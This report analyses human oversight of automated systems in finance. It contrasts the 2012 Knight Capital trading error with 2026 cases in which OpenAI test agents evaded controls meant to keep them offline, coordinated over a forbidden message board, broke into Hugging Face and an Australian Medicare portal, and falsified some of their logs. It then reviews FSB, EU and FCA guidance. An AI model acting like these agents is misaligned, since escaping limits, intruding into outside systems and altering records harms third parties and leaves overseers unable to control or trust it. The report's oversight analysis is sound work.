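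The error began with a function of the router that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. The function relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. On 1 August the eighth server therefore ran the old function without a working counter and kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete.

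Over about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

People at Knight could have caught the error at several points. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their monitoring screen did not show the limit, gave no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy.

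A person monitoring the account could not have enforced that limit. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so the account passed its limit within the first second. Only an automatic control tied to the limit could have stopped trading that quickly. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the router.

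Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. While orders kept going out, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to run the old function too. Knight had no procedure for such an incident. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the staff had causal power but lacked epistemic access. They could have disconnected the router, and they saw that something was wrong, but they did not know what. Disconnecting it before looking for the cause would have required much less knowledge. It would also have halted a system that handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, which may have made people reluctant.

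Knight bore the loss itself, and the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. The $12 million penalty, the SEC's first under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013), was small by comparison. Knight's orders also caused some other investors to trade at worse prices and some at better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

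Knight had an earlier warning, with a smaller loss, in October 2011. One of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when trading began on Monday. Knight corrected that system but did not examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Its compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. In that assessment and in later reviews, Knight did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

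### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models, running as agents, were allowed to attack practice targets inside the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had reduced safeguards and ran behind controls designed to keep them off the internet. They got past those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

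METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. On the evening of 8 July one agent set up a message board for the others, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

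The agents posted an average of nearly ten messages a minute for five days. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 29 working weeks to read them. But the first message was already a sign of a fault, because OpenAI meant to isolate these agents and they should have exchanged none. Automatically checking for any message at all is much simpler than judging what 70,000 messages mean, though someone has to realize beforehand that agents could use the channel.

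Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, so it is unclear whether a person stopped them. Traffic on the board fell sharply towards the end of the next day, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, nine days after the attack began and twelve days after the first message on the board.

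METR's account is independent but has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published text, although METR writes that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

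In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents falsified part of the record of their actions. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, but overseers who check agents afterwards by reading their logs need records that the agents cannot change.

### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar behaviour and found an earlier case from June, in which one of its agents had entered a government portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

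OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into the Medicare web portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. (Reports that give the date as 18 June probably use American time.) Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the data included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

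| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
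| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

Two long delays account for most of this time. OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn what its agent had done, then at least another 29 days to tell the Australian government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and now considers this a mistake. OpenAI eventually wrote to an address for security tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours.

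OpenAI's unread e-mail to Services Australia mattered much less than the 97 unread e-mails at Knight. Knight's staff might have prevented the whole loss if they had read those e-mails in time. Services Australia would have learned of the breach only a day earlier, after 83 days instead of 84, by opening OpenAI's message at once.

The agency had not noticed the intrusion itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A similar breach by another company's agent could therefore still be unknown if that company never searched its old records.

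The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Investigating the incident may have cost more than the direct harm. OpenAI reported spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for this and other possible incidents, and the Australian government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which compiles other outlets' coverage, reports that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also reports that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences, although the government has since announced that AI companies will have to report such breaches.

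### Why Knight noticed within minutes

Knight's senior staff saw that something was wrong as soon as the market opened. OpenAI took nine days to notice a problem in one case and up to 54 days in the other. Software speed doesn't explain the difference, because Knight's router acted far faster than OpenAI's agents.

A better explanation is where the damage appeared. Knight's unwanted shares appeared in one of its own accounts, which senior staff were watching on a screen, and the firm stood to lose money on them. The Medicare breach did no visible damage to OpenAI when it happened. The agent was supposed to return figures on medical spending, so an answer containing such figures would have given a reader little reason to ask where they came from.

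If this explanation is right, a bank should expect to notice some of its agents' errors much sooner than others. If an agent pays the same supplier twice, the bank loses money, and someone will probably find the second payment when reconciling the accounts. If the agent gives a customer a wrong reason for refusing a loan, the accounts still balance, and the customer who is harmed may not know enough to complain. Three cases can't establish such a pattern, and Knight's staff also had a monitoring screen, though a poor one. But the difference suggests that a bank should look hardest for errors that harm others without losing the bank money.

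Knight's staff noticed the problem early but still took about 45 minutes to stop the orders, even though the firm bore the cost. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents a week after the attack had ended, so a better emergency procedure would have helped only if the company had also detected the attack sooner.

### Checks that worked

Of these cases, oversight came closest to succeeding in a later intrusion in New South Wales. Kwon told the inquiry in October 2026 that OpenAI now monitors models in real time while it tests them during training, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to tell the state government about the intrusion within 48 hours, whereas the Australian government had waited 83 days to hear about the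 Medicare breach.

The alarm did not prevent the intrusion, and the only account of it comes from a company that was defending itself before parliament. When OpenAI added the monitoring, it also decided to notify those affected immediately, even with incomplete information. Monitoring alone would have removed at most 54 of the 83 days in the Medicare case, because the other 29 resulted from a decision by people who already knew.

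Before the agent turned to the Medicare portal, it also tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, but a computer system blocked it. When the affair became public, Marles said the agent's contacts with that institute and two other bodies appeared "entirely normal", with access only to public information. Information Age later included the failed attempt in a timeline drawn from the released documents. When an attempt is blocked, no data is lost and there is little to investigate, so even a well-documented case can leave out the defence that worked.

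People checking documents did help at Services Australia. Staff found OpenAI's message a day late, during a daily check of the inbox, and the security team then tested the claim instead of accepting or dismissing it. The testing took from Friday to Tuesday. This is a modest example of human oversight working, since the staff had a specific warning and knew what to look for.

Errors caught inside ordinary businesses are even less likely to become public. Mitchell and colleagues list silently deleted files, unauthorised financial transactions and the publication of private data among the risks of agents. If an employee restores the files from a backup, or a clerk rejects a wrong payment before it leaves the bank, the firm has little reason to tell anyone. The public record therefore contains mostly errors that reached outsiders or caused losses too large to hide.

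Invented references in professional writing are a partial exception, because the finished document is often public and anyone can look up its sources. The earlier figure of about one in 20 conference papers covers every accepted paper, including those nobody complained about, so it is much better evidence of frequency than a single report. But it doesn't count invented references that authors and reviewers removed before publication.

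### Why cases do not give an error rate

OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. These figures seem sufficient to calculate a rate. With one billion runs, 100 organisations would be one organisation for every ten million runs.

That figure would mean very little. The 100 organisations are only those OpenAI has identified so far, and it is still looking. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the review goes back to November 2025. The billions of runs probably include many in which the agent could not realistically reach an outside system. One organisation can also account for many runs, since about 700 agents took part in the attack on one company. These were test and training runs of OpenAI's own models, some with reduced safeguards, so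 the rate for a customer's agent could be higher or lower.

Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable intrusion into Australian government websites. This result is also hard to interpret, because it is reassuring only if the search would have detected such an intrusion.

A proper estimate would need investigators from outside the company with access to much more than a finished case report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks they should be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes, to test what caused it.

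Even then, the result would be an error rate. To measure how often human oversight catches errors, investigators would also have to count the actions that a person stopped. A company could record these as they happen, noting what the agent proposed and why the reviewer objected. None of the three main cases includes such a record.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Hugging Face, 2026 | Medicare portal, 2026 |
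|---|---|---|---|
| What the system had permission to do | Send orders to exchanges without approval | Attack practice targets inside a closed test | Research medical spending |
| Who could have seen the error | A second technician, the recipients of 97 e-mails, senior staff watching positions | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and Services Australia |
| How long it ran | About 45 minutes | About three days, 11 to 13 July | About an hour |
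| When the operator noticed | At the market's opening, without knowing the cause | Nine days after the attack began | Up to 54 days later |
| What stopped it | Knight stopped the orders, after a failed repair | Unclear: many agents' runs ended for unknown reasons | No one intervened |
| Known cost | Over $460 million in losses and a $12 million penalty | No reliable total | "Relatively minor" impact, plus the cost of investigations |
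| Who paid | Knight, and some investors through worse prices | OpenAI for its own review; Hugging Face's costs are unknown | OpenAI and the Australian government, each for its own investigation |

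## What financial law and supervisors ask of human overseers

The SEC fined Knight Capital under a binding rule on brokers' access to markets. General rules like that one also apply to firms that use AI, but much of what financial supervisors have written specifically about AI is guidance. This guidance describes what supervisors expect of the people who check AI systems. A firm could meet every expectation and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

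The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities but has no power to bind them, has produced one of the most detailed texts. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), put out for consultation on 10 June, sets out 12 practices that banks, insurers and other financial firms can choose from and adapt to their size and to the risk of each use. The law firm Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that the practices will still influence supervisors.

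### Meaningful and nominal oversight

The tenth practice concerns human oversight. The FSB calls oversight meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and nominal when a firm has it mainly to meet a formal requirement. In the terms used by Sterz and colleagues, authority corresponds to causal power, ability largely to epistemic access, and incentive to fitting intentions. Their other condition, self-control, has no clear counterpart in the FSB's description. The chapter on oversight doesn't mention fatigue or suggest a limit on how many decisions one person checks, although a capable and willing reviewer may stop noticing errors late in a long session.

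Incentive is the easiest of the three to overlook. Suppose a bank trains its loan officers to assess a model's recommendations and lets them overrule it, but pays them a bonus for each application they finish. The officers have ability and authority, but they lose money whenever they stop to check. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. Participants in the European lending experiment had no such financial incentive, although they could have resisted a biased adviser. Quality is hard to measure, though. A bonus for each rejection would encourage needless ones, so the bank would need to judge officers on cases where it already knows the right answer.

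The FSB also wants the staff who monitor a system after launch to be different from those who designed it. A firm that buys a system from an outside provider should ask how well its own staff could oversee it, and what human checks the provider makes when updating the model. After an update, a reviewer's experience with the old version's mistakes may be a poor guide to the new version's.

### From approving every decision to hearing appeals

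The FSB lists six common forms of human oversight and lets firms choose among them according to risk, cost, technical feasibility and the law.

| Form | What people do | The FSB's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | A health insurance claim |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from an AI system that helps with monitoring | Automated performance alerts |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when needed | A chatbot alerts staff to a frustrated customer |
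| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy a system has, set limits and manage its overall effects | Highly autonomous agents |
| Kill switch | Halt the system, or return it to human operation in stages | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and provide redress | A customer suspects bias in a loan refusal |

According to the FSB, having a human approve every decision may suit situations where accuracy matters more than speed. But human approval doesn't guarantee accuracy, as Anthropic's test with planted commands showed.

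Human overseers can step in when needed only if something alerts them. A customer who gets a wrong but polite answer about a pension may be satisfied, so a chatbot that checks for frustration won't alert anyone. Confidence scores, which the FSB also mentions as a signal, have the same weakness when a wrong answer gets a high score.

Customers start appeals, so an appeal can reveal errors that cost the bank nothing and don't appear in its accounts, but only if the customer suspects a mistake. If a bank wrongly refuses 50 loans and one applicant in ten appeals, staff will review five of the 50.

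### Spotting a rubber stamp

The FSB advises firms to analyse their overseers' decisions. If people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, they may be rubber-stamping. If they constantly override the agent, it may be pursuing something other than what the firm wants.

A long run of approvals is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, and an attentive reviewer catches 70% of those and never rejects a right one. The chance that this reviewer approves 200 actions in a row is

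$$(1-0.01\times 0.7)^{200}\approx 0.25$$

So one attentive reviewer in four would produce such a run. A run of 500 would be much more suspicious, because an attentive reviewer would have only about a 3% chance of producing it. But if a better agent gets only one action in 1,000 wrong, the same reviewer has about a 70% chance of approving 500 in a row.

A firm therefore needs audits or planted errors, as well as approval logs, to judge its reviewers. The FSB asks firms to assess whether their overseers are effective, but its chapter on oversight does not recommend planting errors or set a minimum share of errors that reviewers should catch.

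### When AI does the monitoring

In June the FSB warned that agents "pose a distinct challenge for human oversight", as CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reported. An agent could depart from a firm's intentions before staff can notice or intervene, so the consultation lists many controls that take effect before an agent acts. Firms can give each agent an identifier and only the permissions its task requires. They can require one or two people to authorise payments above a certain value, and keep agents from using payment systems directly. They can also record the tools an agent uses, its intermediate steps and its stated reasons, so that staff can see whether it looked up more customer records than it needed.

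The FSB concedes that some monitoring may have to be continuous or performed by AI, but says firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability". Anthropic's test supports the use of AI monitoring, since its classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Such a monitor can still share blind spots with the agent it watches. For testing, the FSB recommends comparing a model with one that uses different data or methods. A firm could choose its monitor on the same principle, which would help avoid shared blind spots.

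The second half is less clear. Suppose a manager's agents make 50,000 payments overnight under an AI monitor, and one goes to the wrong account. According to Sterz and colleagues, the manager wasn't morally responsible for failing to stop it, because they had no way to know about it. The manager may well be responsible for choosing a poor monitor or never testing it. The bank may be legally liable regardless of what anyone knew. A firm that writes "the manager is accountable" in its policy should say which of these it means, because the manager can only prepare for some of them.

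### What the FSB changed in October

The FSB published its final report on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents, citing feedback on the draft and firms' growing interest in using them. The FSB now says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, and it calls more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses critical. The June draft had already suggested checkpoints for high-risk actions, so the change is mainly in emphasis. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the right amount of oversight still depends on a system's autonomy, complexity and explainability, and on what is at stake.

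What triggers human review largely determines whether people can do the job. If a bank's agents propose 20,000 payments a day and each takes two minutes to review, checking them all would require about 95 people reviewing for seven hours a day.

| Share of payments that trigger approval | Approvals per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 2 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 10 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 96 |

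Even in the first row, each reviewer gets about 200 requests a day, and Anthropic's testers already caught fewer dangerous commands after 50. A bank might do better with fewer requests and more time for each. Triggers other than payment size also make sense, since a first payment to a new account may deserve more attention than a larger one to a supplier the bank has paid for years.

The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms adapt their staffing procedures to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison has some practical use. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) compares starting an agent to hiring someone, because in both cases the firm assesses abilities, grants access, arranges supervision and widens the role as trust grows. But it calls the comparison only structural, because agents have no clear legal status, moral responsibility or reputation to protect.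 A manager who supervises an agent like a new colleague might rely on common sense or career concerns that the agent doesn't have.

The FSB has replaced the comparison with a warning that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they get new tools or prompts. An approval can therefore go out of date. If a bank tests an agent that reads invoices and later lets it send e-mails, the original test doesn't cover what it might send.

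DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) includes a case study of a large life insurer. During testing, people could manipulate the insurer's agents into trying to access systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. This is a good argument for firms to attack their own agents before launch, though a single case can't show how many other firms would have found these problems.

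### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but its rules on human oversight cover a narrower set of uses. Its high-risk systems include those that assess a person's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud, and those that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An agent that pays invoices or trades shares doesn't fall into these categories. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

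Article 14 tells the provider to build the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or ignore, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

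Under Article 26, the firm using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The firm must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its logs.

This covers the ability and authority in the FSB's definition well but doesn't mention incentive. The lending experiment suggests that the omission matters, because a warning about discrimination did not stop participants from passing on the model's bias. A bank could add the incentive itself by following the FSB's advice on performance measures.

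The division between provider and user creates a further difficulty for generative models. A provider can describe the usual errors of a credit-scoring model, but if a bank has a language model write an assessment of each applicant, the likely errors depend heavily on the bank's instructions and documents, which the provider may never see.

### Named managers, ratings and effective challenge

The UK relies on existing financial rules for AI. On 19 October 2026, its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the FCA's paper follows a parliamentary committee's recommendation and contains 20 short case studies. The FCA's paper draws partly on work for the Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned to examine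 AI's effect on retail financial services.

The FCA also contrasts meaningful oversight with box-ticking, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). It found firms that had deployed AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. Staff had no clear way to report emerging risks or challenge decisions. A clerk at such a firm might have the causal power to reject one bad output, but not to get the system that keeps producing them fixed.

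UK law gives named senior managers responsibility for particular parts of a firm, and the FCA expects them to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas. These managers are in command rather than in the loop, and may never read an output. They could still ask each month how many of the errors planted to test their reviewers were caught, because the number of reviews completed would show very little about whether the reviews work.

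Firms can't pass this responsibility to a technology supplier. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA has consistently said that firms remain responsible for compliance and for what happens to customers. Many of the FCA's examples concern generated text rather than agents. Some firms assumed that their AI's output was clear without testing it on different groups of customers. Another firm used AI to reword its replies to complaints. Before using the new wording, it tested it on a sample of customers, who were better placed than its own reviewers to judge clarity, and they found it clearer.

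Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), led the international project behind the FSB's consultation (FSB, 2026). In November 2025 MAS had proposed its own guidelines, under which firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. Reliance is a useful addition because the same summary tool carries more risk in a team that acts on its summaries without reading the documents than in one that reads both.

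In 2011, long before banks used generative models, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued model-risk guidance, SR 11-7, that asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence, which closely resemble the FSB's incentive, ability and authority. But the challengers examined the model as a whole, while many overseers of AI examine one output at a time. The guidance also defined a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, which describes a credit score much better than it describes a written credit assessment or an agent's payment.

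### What firms and others told the FSB

Respondents to the FSB (2026) included associations of American, German and Spanish banks, insurers' associations and private individuals. GFMA (2026), a trade body for firms in the financial markets, welcomed the consultation. In its *Response to Consultation*, techUK, a trade body for technology companies, calls the coverage of human oversight and of risks from agents thorough and in line with its members' experience, but wants more on the role of insurance. These responses are evidence that the industry finds the practices acceptable, but not that the practices prevent errors. Firms also have less reason to resist guidance that no one can enforce directly.

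ICMA (2026), which represents capital market firms, suggested making workforce planning a separate practice, with continuous training for staff. The FSB's final report names workforce deskilling as a risk, according to DIGIT. However, training in how AI works might not be enough to prevent deskilling. Staff also need regular practice at doing the work without AI.

A private respondent, Stephen T, raised the problem that activity by agents can look harmless to each bank and still be dangerous in total, which no single firm's overseers can solve. If a criminal's agent moves £500,000 in 100 transfers of £5,000, spread evenly over 25 banks, each bank sees four ordinary transfers totalling £20,000. A careful reviewer at any of them might reasonably approve all four. Stephen T adds that the banks' defences could also cause harm if many automated systems froze assets at once and left firms short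 of cash. Stephen T proposes that banks share information about fraud by agents, which would give reviewers knowledge they can't get from their own records.

### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do the checking the policies assign them. It also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer objections by pointing to the person who checks the system, and can blame that person when the system fails. Green proposes that before deploying an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

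Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people often can't escape by going to a competitor, but the argument also applies quite well to finance. The FSB lists more intensive human oversight among the possible remedies when tests raise concerns about a system, and it ties the amount of oversight to the system's complexity and explainability. A firm that assigns more people to a system because it is hard to understand may be adding reviewers where each can do least, since ten people who can't tell a good credit assessment from a bad one aren't much better than one.

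The FSB and the FCA both reject oversight that exists only on paper. The FSB suggests alternatives to adding human overseers, such as choosing a more explainable system, restricting a doubtful one to lower-risk work, or retiring it. It says remedies like extra oversight should often be temporary. The FCA wants firms to settle governance while they design a system instead of after they launch it.

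Part of Green's objection still stands, because the FSB's chapter asks firms to assess their overseers but not to show before launch that the overseers can catch enough errors. A bank could test this cheaply by giving 20 loan officers a set of generated assessments, some with planted errors, and counting how many errors they find. If they found only a third of the errors, the bank would know before lending any money that its human check is weak, and could redesign the task or decide not to use the system.

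### What the rules ask of training data

Under the FSB's data practice, data used to train, test and run AI should be accurate, complete, reliable and secure. These standards also apply to generated data, for which completeness is the most demanding. If a bank trains a fraud detector partly on generated transactions, each transaction may look realistic while the rarest kinds of fraud are missing. A reviewer who checks the records one by one would not notice the gap. The FSB also mentions controls on data provenance, meaning records of where data came from, as part of cyber security. These records would also help a developer filter out generated data or limit its share.

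Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, if a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. Such a loop can form in lending, because a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. A model that wrongly refuses people from one district never receives the data that would correct it, and retraining on the bank's own records then confirms the mistake. Although the model doesn't generate these records, its refusals limit which ones exist, much as a verifier's rejections limit which examples the next model learns from. Lending to a small random sample of the applicants whom the model would refuse could reveal the error, though it would also lead to some extra defaults.

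The FSB also recommends that AI systems learn from oversight decisions. Firms should track when people override a recommendation, look for patterns and use them to improve both the system and the oversight. An override with a stated reason is probably a good training example, because someone stopped to disagree. But an approval may be only a click, and Mitchell and colleagues fear that careless approvals will teach the next agent the wrong lesson. The FSB's advice to assess the overseers could guard against this if firms follow it before they retrain the system. Otherwise they won't know which of the overseers' decisions the system should copy.

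## How financial firms limit, reverse and pay for errors

Banks and trading firms also have controls, many of them older than generative AI, that work even when nobody notices an error in time. They test models and data before using them, limit how much money a system can move before it has to stop, and decide in advance who will reverse or pay for a mistake.

### Testing generated data before using it

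Financial firms generate artificial records, or synthetic data, when real ones are confidential or scarce. In March 2024 the FCA published a report on synthetic data by 21 experts from finance, the public sector, technology vendors and consumer groups. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA issues report by Synthetic Data Expert Group on using synthetic data* (2024), the report covered adding to scarce data and reducing bias, testing models, and sharing data to control fraud. The Synthetic Data Expert Group's *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025) then gave advice on making and checking the data. This advice reflects the members' experience and is not FCA guidance.

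GANs are among the methods it lists. For card payments, the generator produces table rows, each with an amount, a time and a merchant. A bank can train a fraud detector or a credit model on the generated rows. A trading firm can generate artificial price histories to see how a strategy might do in a crash.

The easiest way to test generated data is to compare its averages, spreads and correlations with those of the real data. This finds large mistakes, such as amounts on the wrong scale, but can miss complicated patterns. A more useful test is to train one model on generated data and another on real data, then try both on real records. If they do about equally well, the generated data probably contain the patterns that matter for the task.

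The bank should set those test records aside before it trains the GAN. Otherwise the GAN may memorise some of them and pass copies to the model, which then looks better than it is. The Synthetic Data Expert Group advises firms to investigate improvements they can't explain. Copies also threaten customers' privacy, so the group suggests that testers attack the synthetic data, for example by trying to find out whether a particular person's record was in the original set.

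Rare losses are the hardest to test for. A bank might have 1,000 frauds among a million transactions. In 995 of them, a thief took €100 with a stolen card. In the other five, a criminal took over a company's account and stole €50,000. The five takeovers are 0.5% of the frauds but 72% of the money lost. If a GAN never generates a takeover, the share of frauds in its output falls only from 0.1% to 0.0995%.

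Testing on real records may not reveal the gap either. If the bank sets aside a fifth of its data for testing, the test set has about 200 frauds, including one takeover on average. Missing every takeover lowers a detector's catch rate by about half a percentage point, while chance alone typically moves that rate by about two points. Measuring the money caught instead of the number of frauds would make the failure obvious if the test set contained a takeover. About a third of randomly chosen test sets would contain none, so the bank has to include some deliberately.

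Firms may also deliberately add rare events to training data, as the Synthetic Data Expert Group notes. This changes what a fraud detector's scores mean. If frauds make up 10% of the training data but 0.1% of real payments, a payment that the detector rates as 50% likely to be fraudulent is actually about 0.9% likely to be. Someone has to correct the scores before the bank uses them to block customers' cards.

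Generating more examples adds little information about a rare event. Ten years of market prices cover about 2,500 trading days. A crash that happens on one day in 1,000 would appear two or three times on average, and there is an 8% chance that it wouldn't appear at all. A generative adversarial network (GAN) can turn those ten years into a million artificial days, but its crashes would still be based on the two or three real ones. An agent-based model instead simulates traders or criminals using rules that experts write. The experts can include a fraud that has never happened, but any mistake in their assumptions ends up in the data.

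### Limits on what a trading system can do

No test covers every failure, so the rules on automated trading also limit the damage a faulty system can do. In the United States, the federal rule *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers with access to an exchange to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. Their controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. FINRA's *Market Access* explains that the rule is meant to protect other market participants and the financial system as well as the broker.

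A limit on the size of single orders catches an order typed with three extra zeros. It would have done little at Knight Capital, whose 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares each. Firms can catch many small orders, whatever their cause, by limiting their combined total.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more detailed and covers the whole life of a trading algorithm.

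| When | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Test away from the live system, have a designated person authorise the launch, and set limits on orders, positions and markets |
| Before each order | Block orders with an abnormal price, value or size, and limit the number of messages |
| After a set number of repeated executions | Disable the system automatically until a designated employee turns it back on |
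| During trading | Have the trader and an independent risk function monitor it, with alerts within five seconds |
| In an emergency | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once |
| Every year | Test the systems with twice the highest volume of the previous six months |

Automatic disabling after repeated executions is especially relevant to agents because it stops the system even if every order looks normal, and the system continues only if a person re-enables it. But the regulation lets the firm choose the number of executions, and if the firm sets it too high, the control never operates.

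A firm may send an order that its controls have blocked, for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk function verifies the order and a designated person authorises it. This is a form of dual authorisation, and its value depends on how independently the two people check. Two people who each miss 30% of errors would together miss 9% if they checked independently, but about 20% if the second half the time accepted the first one's decision without checking.

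The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, aims to make national supervisors apply these rules more consistently. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reports that the briefing treats hard blocks, which reject an order, as mandatory, and soft blocks, which show a warning that the trader can dismiss, as strongly recommended. That ranking is sensible because people readily approve requests.

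### What a €20,000 cap does

An agent that pays bills can have similar limits. An agent that makes 10,000 payments of €200 in an eight-hour day makes about one every three seconds. If it starts sending every payment to the wrong account and someone notices after 30 minutes, it will have misdirected 625 payments worth €125,000. A €20,000 cap on total unapproved payments would stop it after 100 payments, in under five minutes.

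The cap also stops the agent when nothing is wrong. The agent pays out €2 million on a normal day, so a person has to approve another €20,000 about 100 times. At two minutes per approval, this takes more than three hours. The table compares other caps.

| Control | Money gone when the agent stops | Time until it stops | Approvals on a normal day |
|---|---|---|---|
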